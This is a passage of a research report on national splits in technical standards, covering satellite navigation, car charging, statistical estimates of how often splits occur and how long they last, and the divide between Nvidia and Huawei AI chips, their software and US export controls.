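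The Soviet Union launched the first satellites of its own navigation system, GLONASS, in 1982. GPS satellites all transmit on the same frequencies, each with its own code, whereas GLONASS satellites originally transmitted on different frequencies. A receiver made only for GPS could not use GLONASS signals.

The European Union approved the development of Galileo in 2002, mainly to avoid depending on a foreign military system. China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003 but then concentrated on its own system, BeiDou. Galileo began its first services in 2016 and BeiDou completed its global network in 2020, so the EU and China each have a service that no foreign government can switch off.

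The separate satellite systems still came to share some signal features. American officials at first opposed Galileo, partly because one of its planned signals would have overlapped with a new military GPS signal, so jamming Galileo in a war would also have disrupted GPS. In 2004 the two sides agreed to separate their restricted signals and to use a common design for a civilian signal. The newest civilian BeiDou signals share a central frequency with those of GPS and Galileo, which makes it simpler to build receivers that use all three systems.

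Receivers for both GPS and GLONASS were on sale by the mid-1990s. Mass-market phones added GLONASS from 2011, after Russia threatened to tax imported phones that lacked it. Phone makers also had a good technical reason to add it, since a receiver that uses several systems can pick up more satellites between tall buildings. The systems keep slightly different time, so the receiver has to correct for the difference, which it can do on the same chip.

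By the definitions used here, GPS and GLONASS were split and are now bridged. This classification overstates the split, because GPS works worldwide and a traveller could still use a GPS receiver in Moscow. Duplication also met little resistance because navigation receivers only receive signals. A phone in Turkey can use BeiDou without any agreement between Turkish and Chinese companies, whereas Russia's Mir cards worked there only if Turkish banks were willing to risk American sanctions. The governments that built the extra systems bore most of the cost, and users got better service.

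### Car charging

Fast-charging connectors for electric cars diverged around 2010, mostly because companies wanted to sell cars before the industry had agreed on a standard. Japanese firms, including Nissan and Tokyo's electricity company, promoted CHAdeMO. German and American carmakers developed the Combined Charging System (CCS), while Tesla designed its own connector. China issued a national standard, GB/T, in 2011 and revised it in 2015.

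| Market | Main fast-charging connector in 2026 | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| China | GB/T | A new connector, ChaoJi, exists but has not replaced it |
| Europe | CCS, European version | Settled; older CHAdeMO chargers are disappearing |
| North America | CCS, American version, and Tesla's design | New cars are moving to Tesla's design |
| Japan | CHAdeMO | Some carmakers are turning to Tesla's design |

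How hard it is to build a charging adapter depends more on how the car and charger communicate than on the different shapes of the plugs. The car and charger exchange data to agree on a safe voltage and current. Chargers with Tesla's connector can use the same data signals as CCS, so an adapter between the two needs hardly any electronics. CHAdeMO and GB/T use a different type of data link, so an adapter between either of them and CCS has to translate the messages.

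Europe reduced its internal divisions mainly through regulation, and North America through carmakers' own choices. In Europe, French and Italian companies supported one plug for ordinary charging and German companies another. The European Commission backed the German design in 2013, and a 2014 directive made it and the European version of CCS the minimum requirement for new public charging points. In North America, Tesla published its design in November 2022. Ford and General Motors agreed in 2023 to adopt it, and most other carmakers followed, although federal subsidies for charging stations required CCS at the time. Carmakers wanted access to Tesla's fast-charging network, the largest in the region, and the same kind of network effect had drawn phone operators to GSM.

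There is less reason for charging standards to converge between regions, because hardly anyone drives from China to Germany and carmakers fit the local socket to the cars they export. Industrial rivalry caused most of this split, and governments then wrote parts of it into national and European rules. China's standard is the closest example of sovereignty pressure, since the government wanted to build up a domestic electric-car industry. But companies elsewhere had already created rival connectors, so the split would probably have happened without China.

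### Episode records

TD-SCDMA is in the mobile phone records, so it is not repeated here. The Soviet computers have one row because the IBM copies ended the split that the domestic designs had begun. Counting each family of computers separately would give one split and one case without a split. Car charging is included for comparison as an industrial split. Several adapter dates are approximate.

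| Technology | Year and cause of pressure | Split? | First practical adapter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers | About 1950; wish for independence, and Western export controls | Yes | None identified | Reconverged on IBM's design from 1972, with imperfect compatibility |
| Wi-Fi security | 2003; China's WAPI mandate | No | Phones with both systems, about 2010 | Common Wi-Fi standard, with WAPI added in China |
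| Video compression | 2002; China's AVS programme | No | Not needed; chips decode several formats | AVS3 an option in DVB's standards since 2022 |
| Home device connections | 2003; China's support for IGRS | No | Not needed | IGRS had few users abroad |
| Video discs | 2003; China's support for EVD | No; EVD had few users | Players for both EVD and DVD, from the start | EVD abandoned by about 2010 |
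| Colour television | 1965; French and Soviet support for SECAM | Yes | Sets for both PAL and SECAM, 1970s | Partly reconverged on PAL from 1990; digital television then replaced both |
| Digital television | 1986; Europe's rejection of Japan's high-definition system | Yes | Multi-standard receivers, 2000s | Still divided in December 2026 |
| Satellite navigation | 1982, Soviet rival to GPS; 2002, European wish for independence | Yes | Combined receivers, mid-1990s | Bridged; four global systems in December 2026 |
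| *Industrial split:* car charging | About 2010; competing carmakers, with some government support | Yes | Adapters for some pairs of connectors, 2010s | North America reconverging; regions still divided in December 2026 |

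## Counting the cases: how often systems split and how long splits last

About half of the recorded government attempts to control a standard led to a split. Most of those splits lasted for decades, though adapters often appeared much sooner. These findings come from a few dozen cases, so they depend heavily on which cases count and how each is classified.

### Rules for the count

The records for railways, phones, payments, the internet and the smaller technologies contain 34 cases. Three of them (6G, central bank digital currencies and Russia's website certificates) are too recent to classify. In 22 of the other 31, the *control* cases, a government clearly wanted control of the technology or denied it to a rival. In another six, the *looser* cases, a government chose a railway gauge mainly for other reasons. Companies caused the remaining three splits.

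Only the control cases can show how often sovereignty pressure leads to a split. The company cases are on record because they split, so including them would inflate the rate. The other two groups still help estimate how long splits last, because conversion is expensive whoever caused the split.

Each mobile generation counts as one case. A split ends when most of the affected network has joined a common standard. Canada's railway gauge split therefore ended in 1873, when its main lines adopted the common gauge, while Spain's continues despite its new high-speed lines. *Comparison of Wireless Standards-Setting* lists six major incompatible first-generation mobile systems in Europe, and that split ends in about 1992, when GSM arrived there. The colour television split runs until about 2010, because France and Russia kept SECAM until digital television replaced it.

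A national standard that hardly anyone used, such as China's EVD discs, does not count as a split. Neither does a national variant within a common standard. *Will there be a 7G?* (2026) calls this kind of variation "regional profiling" and describes it as the most likely future for mobile networks. If that forecast is right, the table will list 7G as "no split".

The length of each split is measured from the year given for the pressure or the choice of standard, which is often a few years before users encountered incompatible equipment. Where the record gives only a decade, the calculation uses a year near the middle of that decade. A plus sign marks a split that was still ongoing in December 2026.

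| Case and starting year | Mechanism | Group | Split? | Years to first adapter | Years to common standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-ruled Poland, 1839 | Fixed | Control | No | | |
| Canada, 1851 | Fixed | Control | Yes | 15 | 22 |
| Netherlands, 1839 | Fixed | Looser | Yes | None | 27 |
| Baden, 1840 | Fixed | Looser | Yes | None | 15 |
| Russia, 1840s | Fixed | Looser | Yes | Uncertain | 181+ |
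| Spain, 1840s | Fixed | Looser | Yes | 124 | 181+ |
| Australia, 1853 | Fixed | Looser | Yes | Uncertain | 173+ |
| US transcontinental, 1860s | Fixed | Looser | No | | |
| US South, about 1832 | Fixed | Company | Yes | 43 | 54 |
| Great Western, Britain, 1835 | Fixed | Company | Yes | Uncertain | 57 |
| Car charging, 2010 | Fixed | Company | Yes | 5 | 16+ |
| Soviet computers, 1950 | Replaced | Control | Yes | None | 22 |
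| Colour television, 1965 | Replaced | Control | Yes | 10 | 45 |
| 1G phones, 1979 | Replaced | Control | Yes | None | 13 |
| Digital television, 1986 | Replaced | Control | Yes | 19 | 40+ |
| 2G phones, 1991 | Replaced | Control | Yes | 14 | 19 |
| 3G phones, 1998 | Replaced | Control | Yes | 11 | 15 |
| Video compression, 2002 | Replaced | Control | No | | |
| Wi-Fi security, 2003 | Replaced | Control | No | | |
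| Home device connections, 2003 | Replaced | Control | No | | |
| Video discs, 2003 | Replaced | Control | No | | |
| 4G phones, by 2013 | Replaced | Control | No | | |
| 5G phones, by 2021 | Replaced | Control | No | | |
| Online services (Minitel), 1978 | Parallel | Control | Yes | 7 | 24 |
| Satellite navigation, 1982 | Parallel | Control | Yes | 13 | 44+ |
| Card networks, 2002 | Parallel | Control | No | | |
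| Bank messaging, 2012 | Parallel | Control | No | | |
| Instant phone payments, 2016 | Parallel | Control | Yes | 7 | 10+ |
| Early network protocols, 1985 | Layered | Control | No | | |
| Internet Protocol, late 1990s | Layered | Control | No | | |
| Domain names, 2006 | Layered | Control | No | | |

"Fixed" means infrastructure such as track, and "replaced" means equipment that users renew every few years. "Parallel" services run side by side, and "layered" networks put national controls on top of a shared core. These classifications are this report's own, and another researcher could reasonably change several of them.

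### Earlier studies

The closest existing dataset comes from marketing research. *The emergence of dominant designs* (2006) covers 63 kinds of office product and consumer durable, and models whether a single design came to dominate and how long that took. Oddly, a dominant design was more likely where network effects were weak. Perhaps strong network effects make winning more valuable, so rivals hold out longer. Dominance within a product category is different from two countries' equipment working together, so the study's results can't replace a count of national splits.

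Other studies examine a few contests in depth. Den Uijl's *The Emergence of De-facto Standards* divides such contests into six phases and lists 34 factors that can affect them, using cases such as Blu-ray's victory over HD-DVD. These cases help explain how a standard wins, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how often standards split.

Simcoe and Watson also chose their five cases as illustrations. One of them, a contest over 56K modems, was too short to meet the five-year minimum. Two incompatible designs, X2 and K56Flex, went on sale in early 1997, and internet providers needed separate equipment for each. Large providers and many consumers waited, sales disappointed, and the ITU announced agreement on a common standard in February 1998. The durations in the table therefore cover only splits that lasted at least five years, and a new incompatibility may disappear much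 faster.

### How often pressure led to a split

Ten of the 22 control episodes led to a split. With *s* splits in *n* episodes, the estimated rate is

(s + 0.5)/(n + 1) = 10.5/23 = 46 percent

The formula adds half a split and half a non-split to the data. This changes the estimate little here, but it prevents an estimate of exactly zero for a small group with no splits. The uncertainty range is the middle 95 percent of the Beta(s + 0.5, n − s + 0.5) distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate is, given the data. It runs from 26 to 66 percent.

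Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend this interval, or a similar one, for small samples. The usual textbook interval can be too narrow. With 40 cases and a true rate of 50 percent, for example, the nominal 95 percent textbook interval contains the true rate only 91.9 percent of the time. The tables below also use their correction for groups with no splits, which raises the upper limit to 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

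Changing the rules moves the estimate by up to 12 percentage points:

| Rule | Splits / episodes | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control cases only | 10/22 | 46% | 26–66% |
| Five mobile generations merged into one | 8/18 | 45% | 24–67% |
| Six Chinese cases dropped | 9/16 | 56% | 33–78% |
| Bank and card exclusions counted as splits | 12/22 | 54% | 34–74% |
| Looser railway cases added | 15/28 | 53% | 36–71% |
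| Looser and company cases added | 18/31 | 58% | 41–74% |

The six Chinese cases are 3G, 4G, Wi-Fi security, video compression, home devices and video discs. Of these, only 3G split, so excluding all six raises the split rate. A rough estimate of the overall rate is a quarter to two thirds.

The mechanism says little about whether a split will happen, at least with so few cases:

| Mechanism | Splits / control episodes | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
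|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed infrastructure | 1/2 | 50% | 6–94% |
| Replaced equipment | 6/12 | 50% | 24–76% |
| Parallel services | 3/5 | 58% | 21–91% |
| Layered networks | 0/3 | 13% | 0–71% |

Layered networks look different, but three cases are compatible with almost any rate. They also all concern the internet.

### Four railways and the problem with averages

Four European governments chose nonstandard railway gauges at about the same time. Baden converted after 15 years and the Netherlands finished converting after 27, while Russia and Spain remain split from the standard after about 181 years. The two completed splits lasted 21 years on average, but that figure leaves out Russia and Spain. Treating their splits as if they had ended in 2026 gives an average of 101 years for all four. That is far from the length of any of the four splits, and the average will keep rising until both countries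 convert.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It multiplies together the chances of getting past each date on which something happened:

S(t) = ∏(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here S(t) is the share of splits that last longer than *t* years, dᵢ is the number that ended after exactly tᵢ years, and nᵢ is the number still running just before then. The product covers every ending time tᵢ up to *t*. A split that has not yet ended counts in nᵢ for as long as observers have followed it.

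For the four railways, S falls to 1 − 1/4 = 75 percent at 15 years, when Baden converts. The Dutch railway, one of the remaining three, converts at 27 years, which reduces S to 75 × (1 − 1/3) = 50 percent. S has stayed there for more than a century and a half. The estimate cannot show whether Russia and Spain will ever convert.

The chance of conversion fell with time. In the first 27 years there were two conversions in 96 country-years of division, or about 2 percent a year, and there were none in the next 308 country-years.

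Part of the reason is the cost of conversion, which rises as a network grows, as Australia's estimates show. Sorting also contributes, because the countries most willing to convert tend to do so first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group of countries each have a 5 percent chance of converting every year and the other half will never convert. At the start, 2.5 percent of the group converts each year. After 27 years, most of the willing countries have converted, and the annual rate among the remaining countries is 1 percent, although no country's chance of converting has changed. A split that has lasted a long time is therefore likely to last much longer, even if age itself does not make conversion less likely.

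### How long splits lasted

The full table has 18 splits, of which 11 have ended. The shortest completed one lasted 13 years.

| Cases included | Split after 20 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 splits | 76% | 51% | 42% | 25% |
| *95% interval* | *51–91%* | *27–73%* | *18–69%* | *8–53%* |
| Company-made splits dropped | 71% | 43% | 32% | 32% |
| Mobile generations merged | 93% | 65% | 48% | 29% |
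| Chinese case (3G) dropped | 81% | 54% | 45% | 27% |
| Fixed infrastructure only | 89% | 63% | 63% | 38% |
| Replaced equipment only | 50% | 33% | Too few | Too few |

The intervals use a method described in *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials*. It divides the number of splits still running by the estimated share that survive, which gives the size of an equivalent sample with no unfinished cases. At 20 years, that size is 12/0.76, or about 16.

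The *median*, the time by which half the splits have ended, is 45 years for all 18 cases and 24 years without the company-made ones. The 45-year figure is unstable because the estimated share of splits that haven't ended stays at 51 percent from year 27 to year 45, so one more early ending would have reduced the median to less than 30 years. These data don't support an estimate much more precise than two to five decades.

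Merging the mobile generations into one case makes the largest difference at 20 years. Each generation's split ended within 19 years, but phones as a whole stayed divided from 1979 until China adopted 4G in 2013. A manufacturer deciding whether to make two versions of a product needs the figure for separate generations, while the merged figure is more useful to a government that wants to know when its citizens' phones will work everywhere.

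The mechanism matters more for how long splits last than for how often they occur. Half of the splits in replaced equipment had ended by year 19, compared with year 57 for fixed infrastructure. Television is the exception among replaced equipment, with one split that lasted 45 years and another still running after 40. Parallel services have only one completed case, Minitel, and layered networks have no splits to measure.

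As with the four railways, conversion became rarer among the oldest splits:

| Age of split | Endings | Years of division observed | Endings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 years | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| 10–30 years | 8 | 243 | 3.3% |
| 30–60 years | 3 | 180 | 1.7% |
| Over 60 years | 0 | 355 | 0% |

The five-year minimum is part of the reason the first row shows zero. The last row contains only railways, in Russia, Spain and Australia. No electronic system in the table is old enough to show what happens after 50 years of a split, so the long tail may not apply to electronic systems.

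Adapters usually came before a common standard. Three railway splits have no reliable adapter date, which leaves 15 cases. By the same method, 27 percent had a practical adapter within 10 years (interval 10–52 percent) and 64 percent within 20 years (35–86 percent). The median time to an adapter was 15 years, or 11 outside the railways. Merging the mobile generations raises the overall median to 19 years. In the six cases with dates for both, the common standard came 4 to 35 years after the first adapter.

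These figures are probably too optimistic about bridging, because a first adapter may help only a few people, as with India's payment link to Singapore. The method also assumes that cases that leave the sample early would have had the same prospects as those that stay, and Clark and colleagues warn that the results are invalid if this is wrong. Baden and the Netherlands left the sample by converting, perhaps partly because they had no good adapter.

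### Missing and related cases

Dropped proposals leave little evidence, so the table probably contains too few non-splits. If 22 non-splits are missing, as many as there are episodes in the table, the true count is 10 splits in 44 and the estimated rate falls from 46 to 23 percent.

The count also leaves out some splits. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes the incompatible telegraph networks of the nineteenth century, which led to voluntary international standards. Adding the telegraph as a split would raise the rate only to 48 percent. But there could be many undiscovered splits, which are more likely to be in minor technologies.

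The durations are also biased, probably toward short splits, because the railway cases come mostly from Europe, North America and Australia, where historians have studied gauges closely. Puffert finds that Latin America, Africa and Asia resolved less of their gauge diversity, largely because they had less demand for long-distance rail transport. Argentina, for example, still has three regional gauges.

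The cases also influenced each other, most clearly among the Chinese standards and the mobile generations. The Beta interval treats each case as independent, so it is too narrow. If the 22 control episodes contain only as much information as 11 independent ones, five of which split, the interval widens from 26–66 percent to 20–73 percent.

### Choosing a reference class

A new case belongs to many groups at once, and each may have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The same 22 episodes illustrate it:

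| Reference class | Splits / episodes | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began before 1990 | 7/9 | 75% | 46–95% |
| Began in 1990 or later | 3/13 | 25% | 7–50% |
| Technology or generation was new | 10/15 | 66% | 42–86% |
| Common standard already in wide use | 0/7 | 6% | 0–41% |

Splits seem to have become much rarer since 1990. Some of the change may be real, since chips now handle several standards cheaply and companies sell to a world market. The apparent drop may also reflect better records of recent failures, or governments more often challenging standards that already had many users.

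The table includes seven attempts to split from a common standard already in wide use, and none succeeded. They involved bank messaging, payment cards, the Internet Protocol, domain names, Wi-Fi security, video compression and video discs. All ten splits began while the technology, or its latest generation, was still new. Canada's classification is the most debatable, because the Stephenson gauge was already common across the border in 1851, but counting it as a split from an established standard would still leave only one split in eight such cases. Among new technologies alone, the split rate fell less than in the table as a whole, from seven in nine before 1990 to three in six afterwards.

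This pattern fits Puffert's simulation, in which a better gauge usually failed if it arrived after the old one had spread. But it is limited evidence, because it emerged only after the cases had been classified, and anyone who compares enough groups will find a striking difference somewhere. Also, all seven attempts began in the late 1990s or later, five of them mainly or partly because of China.

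Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates two versions of the problem. The first is what the probability of an event really is when the event belongs to many classes. Hájek answers that every probability is conditional, so an event can have one probability given a new technology and another given an established standard without the two conflicting. The second is which of these probabilities should guide a decision, and Hájek concedes that this question remains. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* finds that it becomes easier for someone making many predictions at once, since their errors can be checked across groups, but this is little help to a government with one decision to make.

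### Forecasting with few cases

*Reference class forecasting* uses past cases to correct a judgement about a new one. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) describes the method as choosing a class of similar past projects, finding the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the new project within it. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who distinguished the *inside view*, which relies on the details of the case at hand, from the *outside view*, which relies on the record of similar cases.

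Kahneman worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team estimated that it would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked its curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. The expert had known this history but had not used it in the first estimate.

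The British government adopted the method in 2004 to correct optimistic cost estimates for large transport projects. Forecasters have far fewer past national splits in standards to draw on than railway projects, and their usual error about standards may be pessimism. None of the four internet splits that people predicted or planned, such as a separate Chinese root, had happened by December 2026. The outside view may therefore be most useful here for correcting exaggerated fears of a split.

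Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view can miss outcomes with no precedent, and that a suitable class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. With so few cases, a base rate is best used as a starting point that new evidence can move. Kahneman and Tversky advise shifting a best guess towards the class average and widening its range. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a split at 80 percent, the class average is 46 percent, and the expert's record justifies giving the difference a weight of one third. The adjusted forecast is 46 + (80 − 46)/3, or about 57 percent. The choice of class matters more to this forecast than refining the arithmetic. If the class is the seven established standards, the same expert and weight give 6 + (80 − 6)/3, or about 31 percent.

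## AI chips, their software and data-centre networks

Most large AI models run on *accelerators*, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia is the leading supplier, and Huawei is its main Chinese rival. Both companies' chips can run the same model, but each company's chips need their own low-level software. The US government also limits which chips Nvidia may sell to Chinese companies, and the Chinese government limits which of them those companies may buy. Lifting these limits would not remove the software difference.

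### From a model's code to the chip

A developer usually writes a model in a *framework* such as PyTorch, a free software library that originated at Meta. To multiply two tables of numbers, for example, PyTorch needs a *kernel*, a small program that performs the operation on a particular type of chip. Engineers write the most important kernels by hand, and a *compiler* can generate others. The compiler also translates kernels into the chip's own instructions. It may combine several operations into one kernel, which saves time because intermediate results don't have to travel to memory and back.

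Nvidia's CUDA, released in 2007, includes a language for writing kernels, a compiler and large libraries of prewritten kernels. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend accelerators is CANN, which dates from 2018.

| Step | Nvidia | Huawei | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with a plug-in, or Huawei's MindSpore | Mostly |
| Kernel language | CUDA C++ | Ascend C | No |
| Finished kernels | CUDA libraries | CANN libraries | No |
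| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL | Similar functions, separate code |
| Chip instructions | Nvidia's | Ascend's | No |

In simple cases, a developer can move a PyTorch program to Ascend by installing Huawei's plug-in and changing the device name in the code from "cuda" to "npu". Moving a kernel written in CUDA takes much more work, because the chips organise calculations differently. A CUDA programmer describes what one thread does, and the chip schedules threads in groups of 32. On Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, one type of unit handles tables of numbers and another handles lists, and the programmer has to plan how blocks of data move between memory and those units. Huawei's newer 950 series adds a thread-based mode, which brings it closer to Nvidia's design.

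This incompatibility began as a commercial one. AMD and Google also have their own software for their accelerators, and a compiled CUDA kernel will not run on those chips either. Nvidia's licence forbids reverse-engineering CUDA's compiled output to run it on other makers' chips. This restriction is similar to Nintendo's block on Atari's converter, but developers can still rewrite their own source code for those chips.

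Chinese chipmakers use different alternatives to CUDA. Cambricon has its own software, Hygon's resembles AMD's, and Moore Threads imitates much of CUDA's programming interface, as Soviet engineers once imitated IBM's instructions. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would publish CANN's source code, which could encourage others to adopt it.

### Export controls and Chinese purchase limits

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the government restricted those too. In December 2024 it also restricted *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), the stacked memory chips that accelerators need. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for low-risk sales, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim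 Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

The US government blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, one of the slower chips, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. The Chinese government then began to discourage purchases. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20, and in September it reportedly told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China.

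In January 2026 the United States opened the way for the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip needs a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000:

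Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 15,832. Nvidia's newer B200 does about 4,500 trillion and scores 36,000, so it still cannot be exported to China. Shipments of a permitted chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export.

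In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had American licences for the H200 chip but deliveries were negligible. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Beijing had decided that month to allow limited purchases. Companies would have to explain how many chips they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency.

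ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200 chips in August, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Moon (2026), *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. The US is thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of those chips have to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

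Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and the United States has been closing that route. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to supply a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the chips go. In early November Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

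On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a broader rule to stop Chinese companies, and those from other countries under American arms embargoes, from training advanced models on American chips in overseas data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

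These restrictions divide the market by law, but Beijing's caution in 2026 suggests that it now puts some value on separation for its own sake (the term S in the extended railway model). American permission alone would therefore not restore the old market.

### Who supplies China's accelerators

Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that before the controls the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). The latest figures, for data-centre accelerators in the first half of 2026, come from the market research firm IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The last row is the remainder after the named suppliers.

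| Supplier | Share of units | Units shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000, down 44% in a year |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000, up from just over 300,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | |
| Cambricon | 5% | |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | |
| Hygon | 3% | |
| All others | 19% | |

The named Chinese companies have a combined share of 47 percent. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts the total Chinese share above half.

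Unit counts are a poor guide to computing power. The H20 has about a fifth of the raw computing power of Huawei's Ascend 910C, while the H200 has somewhat more than the 910C. IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34 percent share or whether they include the banned B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Few licensed H200s arrived before August, so they can account for very little of that share.

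Manufacturing limits how much further Huawei can grow, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), a report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues for the research firm Rhodium Group. American controls keep Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, from buying the most advanced equipment, so SMIC's best process for mass production is 7-nanometre. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity in more advanced processes.

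Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough processors for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million Ascend chips in 2027. The high figure assumes that half of China's 7-nanometre capacity goes to Ascend and that the *yield*, the share of processors that work, is 50 percent. The low figure assumes a quarter of the capacity and a lower yield, which would have to be about 20 percent to account for the rest of the fivefold difference. Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 were equivalent to 1.14 million a year, so the low case would mean almost no growth.

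Memory may limit output even more. Huawei has been using a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the Chinese company CXMT aimed to begin mass production of its own HBM in 2026. Rhodium Group considers that plan unproven.

Huawei has exported very few of its accelerators. The company reportedly tried to supply small numbers to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but the plans faded under American pressure. The American government says that Huawei's chips contain American technology, so using them may break its export rules. A similar warning led foreign banks to drop Russia's Mir cards. Buyers also have a practical reason to hesitate, because Huawei's main 910C system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power.

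### Links between chips

Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange results over two kinds of data-centre network. A *scale-up* network joins a group of accelerators so closely that software can treat them almost as one large chip, while a *scale-out* network connects these groups across the building.

Nvidia's scale-up link, NVLink, joins 72 accelerators in a GB200 system. Each accelerator can send data at 900 gigabytes per second, nine times as fast as through an 800-gigabit Ethernet port. AMD, Google, Intel, Microsoft and others developed an open alternative, UALink, whose first specification, from April 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators. Another industry project, which includes Nvidia, is adapting Ethernet for the same purpose. Since May 2025, Nvidia has let some other companies connect their chips to NVLink.

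Huawei's link, UnifiedBus, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in one system, and in September 2025 Huawei announced a system of 8,192 newer chips for late 2026. Faster links help Huawei make up for slower processors by using more of them, though this uses more energy. Huawei has published the UnifiedBus specification so that other manufacturers can use it, but Tencent and China Mobile have backed their own designs.

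The scale-up division is mostly commercial, since there are competing designs in both the United States and China, and Alibaba has a seat on UALink's board. But export controls make Huawei's design more important in China, because customers there cannot freely buy Nvidia's complete systems. Scale-out networks are less divided. Ethernet is common in both countries, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which is adapting it for AI, has had Huawei, Baidu and Tencent among its members.

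Nobody gains much from making NVLink and UnifiedBus compatible. Data-centre operators normally buy all the accelerators in a group from one supplier, and the scale-up links in one data centre do not connect to those in another. The railways Puffert studied changed gauge because they exchanged traffic with their neighbours, which scale-up networks do not do. Several designs could therefore coexist for a long time without much trouble for customers.

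### What it costs to move a model

To move a model to another chip, engineers have to replace and test kernels, and the model may then run more slowly. If it runs at a fraction *r* of its former speed, the operator needs 1/*r* times as many chips to do the same work. For example, a port that retains 80 percent of the speed needs 25 percent more chips.

The published results from Ascend vary widely:

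| Model and company | Work on Ascend | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei, 2025 | Training on about 6,000 chips | 30% of the chips' theoretical speed |
| DeepSeek-R1, in a port by Huawei, 2025 | Answering users on a 384-chip system | 1,943 tokens per second per chip |
| iFlytek's models, 2025 | Joint work with Huawei on 910B chips | Efficiency up from 20% to nearly 80% of a comparable Nvidia system |
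| DeepSeek's next large model, 2025 | Attempted training | Reportedly failed; DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips instead |
| GLM-Image, Zhipu, 2026 | Training an image generator | Completed entirely on Ascend |

The 30 percent in the first row is *model FLOPs utilisation*, the calculations a model needs each second divided by the most the chips could do. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3 on Nvidia chips, but Llama 3 had a simpler structure than the model in the first row. Huawei reached more than 50 percent with a simpler model of its own, so its own engineers can evidently make good use of its chips with its software.

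The DeepSeek-R1 port was also fast. It produced 1,943 *tokens* (fragments of words) per second per chip, slightly more than the roughly 1,850 implied by DeepSeek's figures for the Nvidia H800, a slower chip made for China. But the 910C can't calculate in the eight-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek used, so Huawei had to convert the model to eight-bit integers and check that its answers were still accurate.

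Moving training to a different type of chip seems to be harder than moving everyday use. A training run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so one unstable link or a small numerical error can ruin a lot of work. The Financial Times reported that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train on its Ascend chips, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful run. Most of the good results come from Huawei or its partners, which had reason to publicise them, and these results give little indication of what an ordinary company would have to spend.

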